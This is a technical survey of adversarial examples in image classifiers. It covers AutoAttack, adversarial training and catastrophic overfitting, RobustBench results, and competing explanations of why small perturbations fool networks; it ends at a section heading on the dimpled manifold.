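Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations less dependent on the choices of whoever runs them. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size as it climbs the loss.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels. It uses a loss made of ratios between differences of logits, so multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has no effect on it.
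- FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient at all.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The same 2026 paper shows why this matters with a face-recognition network trained by a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data. At ε = 0.031, the network correctly classified 88.8% of the altered faces against Square alone, 16.9% against FAB, 0.9% against either version of Auto-PGD, and none against all four together.

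AutoAttack also finds errors that a long run of PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 pictures at ε = 4/255. Eleven of them are 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. This difference is enough to change the ranking, as one network is ahead of another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but behind it under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

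Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, also records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each network. For a network that contains a neural differential equation, robust accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack, but the lowest demonstrated is 64.20%. The gap is 18.50% to 7.40% for a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image. According to Huang and colleagues, attacks designed for a specific defence of this kind often break it, and testing such defences properly takes more care and computation.

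### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM is cheap enough to use inside the training loop, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed doing that in the same 2014 paper. Their loss mixes clean pictures with attacked ones:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, J\bigl(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\bigr)$$

The weight α (unrelated to PGD's step size) was 0.5 throughout. Training generates new adversarial examples at every step against the network's current weights, then treats them as fixed while updating those weights. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative doesn't show how the attack would change with the weights.

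The first benefit of adversarial training was higher accuracy on clean digits, with a maxout network's error rate on MNIST falling from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on attacked validation digits, instead of clean ones, to decide when to stop training. Its error rate on clean digits averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error rate of 1.14%, so training on attacked digits prevented some overfitting.

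Adversarial training reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while those made for the trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an adversarial example, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

But the 17.9% error rate is for the attack the network had trained on, and a network can learn to resist that attack in ways that don't carry over to others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio saw this happen with a network they trained on ImageNet, which classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean pictures. They called this label leaking, because the attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label.

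In a linear model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, the FGSM perturbation is −εy·sign(w). The correct label alone determines which of two fixed patterns this is, so a network that learns to recognise the patterns can give the right answer without using the picture. To avoid this leak, Kurakin and co-workers recommended computing the gradient for a label that the network predicts instead of the true label.

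### Adversarial training as a game

Madry and co-workers stated the goal of adversarial training without reference to any one attack. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, it is to find the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\bigr)$$

For each training picture, the attacker picks the input within the budget that maximises the loss, and training picks the weights that minimise the resulting losses. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so FGSM approximates it with one step and PGD with several.

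The extra steps take a lot of computation. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch of pictures. Training on FGSM examples needs two of each, and training on PGD-10 examples needs eleven. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to make single-step training work, and Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in 2020 that they had done so. They started FGSM from a random point within the budget and trained a fairly small network, a PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 43.21%, compared with 44.04% for Madry and co-workers' larger network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with PGD.

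### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and co-workers also described a failure of single-step training called catastrophic overfitting. A network trains normally for some time, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy against FGSM does not fall, and often rises.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. In one run, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. He repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Most of the drop happened between two consecutive saves, when accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

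Pan also compared the direction of the training attack with the direction PGD finds. The cosine between them was 0.82 before the drop and 0.00 after it, meaning the two directions had become unrelated. FGSM was no longer finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean pictures, which would explain the higher clean accuracy.

This is gradient masking again, and it also makes weak versions of PGD overestimate robustness. PGD with only three steps of 2/255 measured the collapsing network's robust accuracy at 86%, which would have made training appear to be going unusually well.

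Such a collapse is possible because FGSM without a random start moves every feature by the full ε, except where the gradient is zero or the value is clipped. Training therefore tests one corner of the box of allowed inputs around each picture. That corner is a good guide to the rest of the box if the loss surface is close to flat, but if the surface curves, the network can be right at the corner and wrong between the picture and the corner, and the training loss does not penalise those errors.

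Researchers disagree about what sets off the collapse:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early symptom. Before the collapse, a few single-step examples already have a *lower* loss than the pictures they came from. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented the collapse in its experiments.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that it previously shared between classes.
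- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label. This is close to the older idea of label leaking.
- Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that the training loss barely registers. Along the path between a robust set of weights and a collapsed one, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its value.

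These accounts are mostly compatible, since they are based on measurements of different things: the examples, the features, the network's response to the perturbation, and the weights. Pan's measurement best explains why training doesn't recover by itself, because if the loss is almost the same on both sides, there is almost no gradient leading back.

*SORA* (2026) reviews remedies that add random noise before the step, adapt the step size during training, or start from perturbations saved from earlier epochs. According to Pan, the failure has reappeared in a new form after each fix. His method keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to it whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops on validation pictures. Resetting was not enough to fix plain FGSM training, so he also penalises differences between the network's logits for clean and attacked pictures. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs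 still collapsed with the penalty alone, but none did when it was combined with resets, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation. Single-step training can therefore work well, but only if a stronger attack is used to monitor it.

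### How robust are the best networks now?

The best results still come from adversarial training with several steps. These are some of RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Single-step (Wong and co-workers, 2020) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
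| PGD (Madry and co-workers, 2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader (Bartoldson and co-workers, 2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the real ones. Much of the recent progress comes from synthetic data made by diffusion models. The extra data helps because networks tend to overfit during adversarial training, so their robustness on new pictures eventually declines while the training loss keeps falling. Huang and colleagues list a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 63.35% with one million synthetic pictures and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second run was also six times as long.

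In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a different network as the most robust, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger evaluation has since reduced that score to 73.10%, which puts the network second on RobustBench. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% for a large vision transformer after 10,000 epochs. RobustBench did not list that network in April 2026, so the only support for the figure is their own AutoAttack run.

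Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The best that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255, and the best networks reach about 60%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) measured 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer. RobustBench's ImageNet leader in 2024 was also a Swin-L, with 59.56% according to *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024).

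Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared RobustBench's entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the entries were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR comparisons are approximate because nobody has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

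All these figures apply to one norm and one budget. Huang and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16, trained for an L∞ budget of 8/255, that keeps 70.69% accuracy under that budget and 69.78% under an L2 budget of 0.5. Wu and colleagues report 84.97% at the same L2 budget for the best network on RobustBench's L2 leaderboard. The size of the training budget also affects robustness. In the 2023 ImageNet comparison, a network trained at 16/255 was less robust at 4/255 than a similar one (41.0% against 46.7%), but more robust at larger budgets such as 8/255.

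## Is linearity really the cause?

The fast gradient sign method may work for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave. Several groups have tested the linear explanation since 2016, and some rejected it outright. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, review the competing theories and find no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

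### Does the original score grow too?

Tanay and Griffin object that the original score w·x grows with the number of pixels just as the attacker's shift does. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

They tested this on the MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. They added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a root mean square of 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many features made almost no difference.

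The earlier example with 784 weights of ±0.05 shows why. Its logit is 2 when the pixel values, each multiplied by the sign of its weight, average 0.051. To bring the logit to zero, the attacker has to change each pixel by 0.051 against the sign of its weight. A picture with 40,000 pixels and the same average requires the same change per pixel.

Having more pixels can let a classifier rely on a weaker signal from each one. Suppose each pixel has a signal of 0.05 towards the correct class, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single pixel is nearly useless. Adding up 784 pixels multiplies the signal by 784 but the standard deviation of the noise by only √784 = 28, so the total signal is 2.8 standard deviations and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. With 40,000 pixels, a signal of 0.007 per pixel gives the same accuracy, and shifting each pixel just over 0.007 away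 from the correct class is enough to fool the classifier on a typical picture.

Interpolated pixels add no independent evidence, so enlarging the digits could not have this effect. Real high-resolution photographs do contain extra detail, which may be why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger pictures were easier to attack. They suggest that the effect was strongest for AI-generated pictures because identifying which generator made a picture depends on weaker cues.

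### A linear classifier with nothing to exploit

Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of 100×100 pictures on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 pictures of each class, a linear support vector machine separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To change the classification, an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also see something between the two classes.

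So linearity is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. This counterexample does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. But it does show that their argument is incomplete, because we cannot use it to predict which datasets will be vulnerable.

The failures of logistic regression and GoogLeNet may also have little in common, which would make the MNIST result weak support for a theory about GoogLeNet. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is easy to see and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon is invisible and looks like noise. The linear argument does not adequately resolve this objection, since it does not predict how large a perturbation has to be until someone has trained the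 classifier and inspected its weights.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Suppose the data occupy a thin sheet in pixel space. The boundary has to cut the sheet in the right place, but it can extend beyond the sheet at almost any angle.

For example, take two classes in a plane with their means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and suppose that the second coordinate hardly varies in real data. A nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closer mean, puts the boundary on the vertical axis, at a distance of 1 from each mean. Now rotate the boundary around the origin by an angle δ. The score becomes

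$$x_1 \cos\delta + x_2 \sin\delta$$

For a point with x₂ = 0, the sign of this score is the same for every δ below 90°, so the rotation does not reduce accuracy. But the distance from each mean to the boundary is cos δ, which is 0.17 at 80° and 0.017 at 89°. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a tiny step almost entirely along x₂, which does not vary in real data.

The angle δ between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier is the *deviation angle*. Tanay and Griffin use it to measure how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are. They reflect the mean i of one class through the boundary to a point m, and compare m with the mean j of the other class:

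$$s = \arctan\frac{\lVert j - m \rVert}{\lVert i - m \rVert}$$

If the reflection lands exactly on the other mean, s is zero. If the boundary almost touches i, then m is almost at i and s approaches 90°. If the boundary passes midway between the means, s equals the deviation angle.

Real data vary at least a little in every direction, but rotating the boundary can still change very few labels. If the data are normally distributed and their variance in one direction is a millionth of their variance in the other, rotating the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels.

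Some tilt improves accuracy, because directions of small variance can contain real information about the class, but any further tilt is overfitting. In experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation kept the boundary close to the nearest-centroid one, and weak regularisation let it tilt far enough to produce strong adversarial examples. This fits the finding by Galloway and colleagues that weight decay, combined with initial weights taken from the class means, made logistic regression harder to fool.

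Boundary tilting is compatible with a linear account, because a tilted boundary is still flat. Boundary tilting identifies which linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. But the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy.

### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear until one of its units switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line between two inputs. It finds where each unit in the first layer crosses zero, cuts the line at those points, and repeats the process on each piece at the next layer. In the two-input network of the previous section, the path of the FGSM step has one cut, three-quarters of the way along, where h₁ switches off.

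They applied the algorithm to lines from test pictures to their FGSM versions and found many cuts. There would have been none if each picture and its adversarial version lay on the same linear piece. The FGSM lines also tended to have more cuts than random lines of the same length. On one of their two datasets, the median ratio was 1.36 for normally trained networks, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more cuts than the random ones.

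This refutes the strictest form of the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument does not depend on that form, because many short straight pieces with similar slopes can form a gentle curve. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged this and also compared the slopes. Along the FGSM line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average, so the tangent at the picture approximates the network's output poorly.

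FGSM can still work despite a large error of this kind, because it depends only on the slope along its own path. For a gradient g with 3,072 normally distributed components, that slope is ‖g‖₁, or about 44 times the length of g. Suppose that further along the path the gradient has gained an unrelated random component 2.5 times as long as g. This typically changes the slope along the path by 2.5 times the length of g, or about 6%. An average error of 250% could therefore barely affect the attack or could ruin it, depending on the error's direction.

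Multi-step attacks such as PGD outperform FGSM, which is better evidence of curvature. If a two-class network had linear logits, FGSM would find the worst input within an L∞ budget, so PGD could not do better. Salvatore and colleagues consider PGD's superiority the main difficulty for the linear theory.

### Robust networks are straighter

If linearity caused the problem, networks trained to resist attacks should be less linear. They are in fact more linear near the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. They measured its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with a budget of 4/255:

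| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

One attack step does much less damage than twenty against the original network, but nearly as much as twenty against the fine-tuned network, which is harder to fool. With ten classes, part of the gap on the original network could arise even if the logits were linear, because the first gradient may not point toward the easiest wrong label.

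They also measured the curvature of the loss, using the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. They estimated the eigenvalues from differences between gradients at nearby inputs, because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero inside each linear piece. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature.

A short calculation shows why curvature matters. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label changes, g its gradient, and ν its largest curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature and a quadratic approximates the loss well, the shortest L2 change that fools the network is

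$$\lVert r^* \rVert = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right)$$

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, this length is 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. The slope at the picture is the same in all three cases, but the loss reaches the threshold sooner when it bends upwards more.

Lower curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples, using a penalty on changes in the gradient instead. Their ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. The penalty alone therefore provided most of the benefit, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points.

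Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest gap between the loss and its tangent anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \bigl|\, \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x) \,\bigr|$$

A network trained against PGD had a γ of around 10 when the attack used one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. With the weaker attacks, the network had lowered its training loss by curving the loss surface so that following the gradient no longer led to strong adversarial examples, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

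Penalising γ and the slope together gave 52.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, which matched the best result of 2019. On ImageNet it gave 47% for perturbations of up to 4/255, which beat the best result of that year, and training was five times faster than adversarial training. The leading networks now reach about 74% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet.

### Why a straight loss protects

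By the definition of γ, a change within the budget can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ. The first term comes from the 2014 argument and remains even when the loss is perfectly linear, so a steep linear loss would still be easy to attack.

A low loss cannot be both straight and steep, however, because it is never negative. If the attacker's best step raises the tangent by ε‖g‖₁, the opposite step lowers it by the same amount. The true loss there is at most γ above the tangent and has to be at least zero, so

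$$\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 \le \ell(x) + \gamma, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ell(x+\delta) \le 2\ell(x) + 2\gamma$$

This ignores the limits on pixel values. Suppose the network gives the right label 95% probability, for a loss of 0.05, and γ is 0.1. No attack within the budget can raise the loss above 0.3, so the right label keeps at least 74% of the probability. If γ is 10, the bound is too loose to be useful.

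Defenders of the linear explanation can reply that these measurements concern the loss, while Goodfellow and colleagues were talking about logits. A classifier with perfectly linear logits still has a curved loss, because the softplus function is curved. The logit in the 784-feature example is exactly linear, yet moving every pixel by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06. The tangent predicts only 0.59, so γ is at least 1.5.

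That reply addresses only part of the objection. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of the networks themselves. Networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds, had up to five times fewer pieces over the same change in input. Robust networks therefore seem to have straighter outputs as well as straighter losses.

If linearity causes adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014, making networks less linear should help, and they tried to do this with quadratic units. This now looks like bad advice within the small distance an attacker may move an input. A loss that curves within that distance will often rise faster than its linear approximation, and if it curves erratically, it may only hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The advice still makes sense over longer distances, because a classifier that is nearly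 flat around each image and changes its output between classes is almost linear close to the data but far from linear overall.

### Networks that have never seen data

The best theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that gradient descent finds adversarial examples for two-layer ReLU networks of this kind with fewer hidden units than inputs. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step is enough, including for networks with smooth activation functions whose hidden layer grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs.

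In this setting, an input with d features has length √d, and the network's output is typically around 1 or −1, with the sign as the label. A step of length about 1 along the gradient flips the sign. For an input with 3,072 features, √d is about 55, so this step is about 2% of the input's length.

The networks are vulnerable because they are almost linear over such a short step. A change of length 1 rotates the input by at most about 1/55 of a radian. The probability that a random ReLU switches on or off is the angle of rotation divided by π, or about 0.6% here. More than 99% of the units therefore stay on the same linear piece, and the gradient at the start of the step is still a good approximation at the end.

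*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the analysis to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the gradient step also works with other activation functions, in two-layer and multi-layer networks.

Random weights also weaken the objection that the original score grows as fast as the shift. If the weights are unrelated to the picture, the terms of w·x have random signs and their sum grows only like √n, while the attack gives all n terms of the shift the same sign, so the shift grows like n. Initialisation schemes usually divide the weights by √n to keep the score at a constant size, so the L1 norm of the input gradient grows like √n. Simon-Gabriel and co-workers studied this growth. For the random two-layer network, cancelling an output of 1 would take an L∞ change of about 0.063 per feature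 with 784 features, 0.032 with 3,072, and 0.005 with the 150,528 of an ImageNet picture.

Training could destroy this pattern by aligning the weights with the data. The √n rule predicts that going from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels reduces the mean squared change needed to fool a network by a factor of 39. In tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues on food photographs and AI-generated pictures, the reduction for undefended convolutional networks ranged from 8 to 132. The needed change did shrink, as predicted, but the range is too wide to confirm the rule.

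Random networks also have adversarial examples, so neither a peculiar dataset nor overfitting is necessary to produce them. But a random network's labels are arbitrary, so flipping the sign of its output is not a mistake in the ordinary sense. The original ResNet-18 in the table above also lost far more accuracy to PGD than to FGSM, so trained networks are less linear over a realistic perturbation budget than the theorems suggest.

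### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and co-workers attribute transfer to *non-robust features*, patterns that are predictive but easily reversed.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to people. The researchers took a picture, say of a dog, chose another label, say "cat", and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They stored the picture with that label, although a person would still see a dog. They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance.

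The new network can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial changes exploit meaningless quirks of one network, but it does not show that every adversarial change consists of useful patterns.

The linear account is compatible with this result. In the earlier example of 784 noisy pixels, each with a lean of 0.05, the pattern of leans predicts the class with 99.7% accuracy, and changing each pixel by 0.1 reverses the pattern. That pattern is a non-robust feature, and the change that reverses it is the 2014 attack. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot explain everything that changes in robust networks, because the whole region of inputs that a robust network labels confidently also shrinks in dimension.

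### Does high dimension make errors inevitable?

Another group of theories is based on *concentration of measure* rather than linearity. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible pictures to "cat", then most of the pictures it calls cats must be close to a picture it calls something else.

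Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem by Shafahi and co-workers for pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value of the probability density of a class. Then a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a picture with another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

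The classifier only has to give the class less than half the volume of the space. If the class were spread evenly over it, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be 99.3%. With 3,072 features, two random points are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is very short.

Natural pictures are far from evenly spread. The 2026 study estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its pictures, with the box aligned to the directions in which they vary most. For 32×32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the average class filled about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the space, or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. Its density must therefore reach at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ somewhere, and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, more than the typical distance between two random points. The problem gets worse at higher resolutions.

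The exact volumes are doubtful, because the study had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed and made 100 altered copies of each photograph to get enough points. But the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply at realistic perturbation budgets.

A small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since the classes also have to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for natural pictures. Some predictions of the geometric theory hold even though its assumptions fail. For example, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks that target a chosen wrong label. Under the extended theorem, the extra change needed to reach that label, rather than any wrong label, should become negligible as the dimension grows. In their experiments, the extra mean squared change shrank as the pictures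 got larger.

Even where concentration of measure applies, it shows only that an adversarial example is nearby. As *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out, it does not explain why FGSM's single gradient step should find it.

### Superposition

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store information. A layer with 100 units has only 100 perpendicular directions, but it may have to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a certain texture. It can do this through *superposition*, in which each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so the activity of one feature slightly changes the reading of another.

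Suppose the direction for "fur" overlaps with each of 100 other directions by 0.05. If an attacker raises or lowers each of those 100 features by 0.2, whichever reduces the reading for fur, that reading falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. This can cancel a fur feature that was fully present, even though the attacker didn't change it directly.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet18, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition. Their claim depends most on whether reducing superposition would make a real image classifier robust, which they did not show.

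*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more cautiously that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. It tests this on networks with a narrow layer that forces features to share dimensions. Correlations in the data influence how the features are arranged, and the arrangement determines which perturbations succeed. Networks trained on similar data should therefore develop similar interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

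Logistic regression has adversarial examples even though it has no hidden layer in which to superpose features, so superposition cannot be the only cause. The calculation for fur also repeats the 2014 argument, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

### What "linear" can still mean

The change in the loss along an attack is the sum of the slopes met along the way:

$$J(x+\eta) - J(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla J(x + t\eta) \cdot \eta \; dt$$

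If the network were strictly linear, the gradient of its logits would be the same at every point on the path. In ordinary trained networks the gradient changes, and often the tangent does not even predict the size of the effect.

FGSM requires much less than linearity. The slope of the loss along its path has to stay mostly positive, so that thousands of tiny contributions add up instead of cancelling. This can happen even in a network with many bends, as long as the signs of the gradient at the original picture roughly match the signs further along the path. Single-step attacks succeed on most pictures when a network has no defence, so this condition must hold often.

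In this sense, "linear" describes how the contributions combine, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces networks that depend on so many weak cues.

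## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

If decision boundaries tilt as Tanay and Griffin describe, the shortest path across one runs in a direction in which real data hardly vary, so adversarial examples should lie off the data manifold. Several groups have tested this, but it is easy to read too much into their results, because almost any small change to an image moves it off the manifold.

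### Measuring the distance

Let x̃ be an altered picture and π(x̃) its *projection*, the point of the manifold closest to it. The distance from the picture to the manifold is then ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂. Close to the original picture x the manifold is nearly flat, so we can split the perturbation η into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it:

$$\eta = \eta_{\text{on}} + \eta_{\text{off}}, \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \eta_{\text{on}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \eta_{\text{off}} \rVert_2^2$$

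In the photographs of the sculpted head, turning the head by one degree moves the image along the manifold, while adding film grain moves it almost entirely at right angles to the manifold. If a perturbation has length 1 and its part along the manifold has length 0.6, the perpendicular part has length 0.8, which is roughly the perturbed image's distance from the manifold. In squared length, 36% of the perturbation lies along the manifold and 64% lies off it.

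The data manifold is hard to find. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making their own dataset, FONTS. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random and drawn in 28×28 pixels. A program draws each image from the letter, the font and six numbers that describe the transformation, so the researchers knew the manifold exactly.

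They trained convolutional networks on these letters and attacked them with PGD, allowing an L∞ change of up to 0.3 and stopping at the first wrong label. To project an adversarial example onto the manifold, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the six numbers that gave the closest picture. That picture was almost always the original one. The distance to the manifold was therefore almost the full length of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the picture nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

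Stutz and colleagues repeated the measurement on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST for which nobody has such a program. They roughly approximated the local manifold with the flat subspace spanned by the differences between the original picture and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from the adversarial example to this subspace again nearly equalled the length of the perturbation.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. In a well-trained network, the loss is close to zero for almost all natural pictures. If it is constant along the manifold, its slope is zero in every direction along the manifold, so the gradient has to point at right angles to it. An attack that follows the gradient then leaves the manifold. (An L∞ attack follows the signs of the gradient, which can point elsewhere. The gradient (1, 3) is at right angles to a manifold running in the direction (3, −1), but its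 sign vector (1, 1) has 20% of its squared length along that manifold.)

### Random noise leaves the manifold too

Small random changes also take a picture off the manifold but rarely cause a network to misclassify it, so leaving the manifold does not make a change adversarial. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural pictures in one class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions. On average, a random perturbation therefore has only 20/3,072, or about 0.65%, of its squared length along the manifold.

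If we change every feature of a picture by 8/255, up or down at random, the picture ends up about 1.73 from the manifold. An adversarial perturbation of the same length, perpendicular to the manifold, would move it 1.74 away.

The same control applies to the measurements by Stutz and colleagues. With six free parameters and 784 pixels, random noise on a FONTS letter has about 0.8% of its squared length along the manifold. On EMNIST, with a 50-dimensional subspace, the figure is 6.4%, so the noisy picture's distance from the subspace is still 97% of the noise's length. In both cases, we should expect random noise to be nearly at right angles to the manifold. To test whether attacks leave the manifold more than random noise does, we have to compare the shares of their squared length that lie along it.

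### The dimpled manifold

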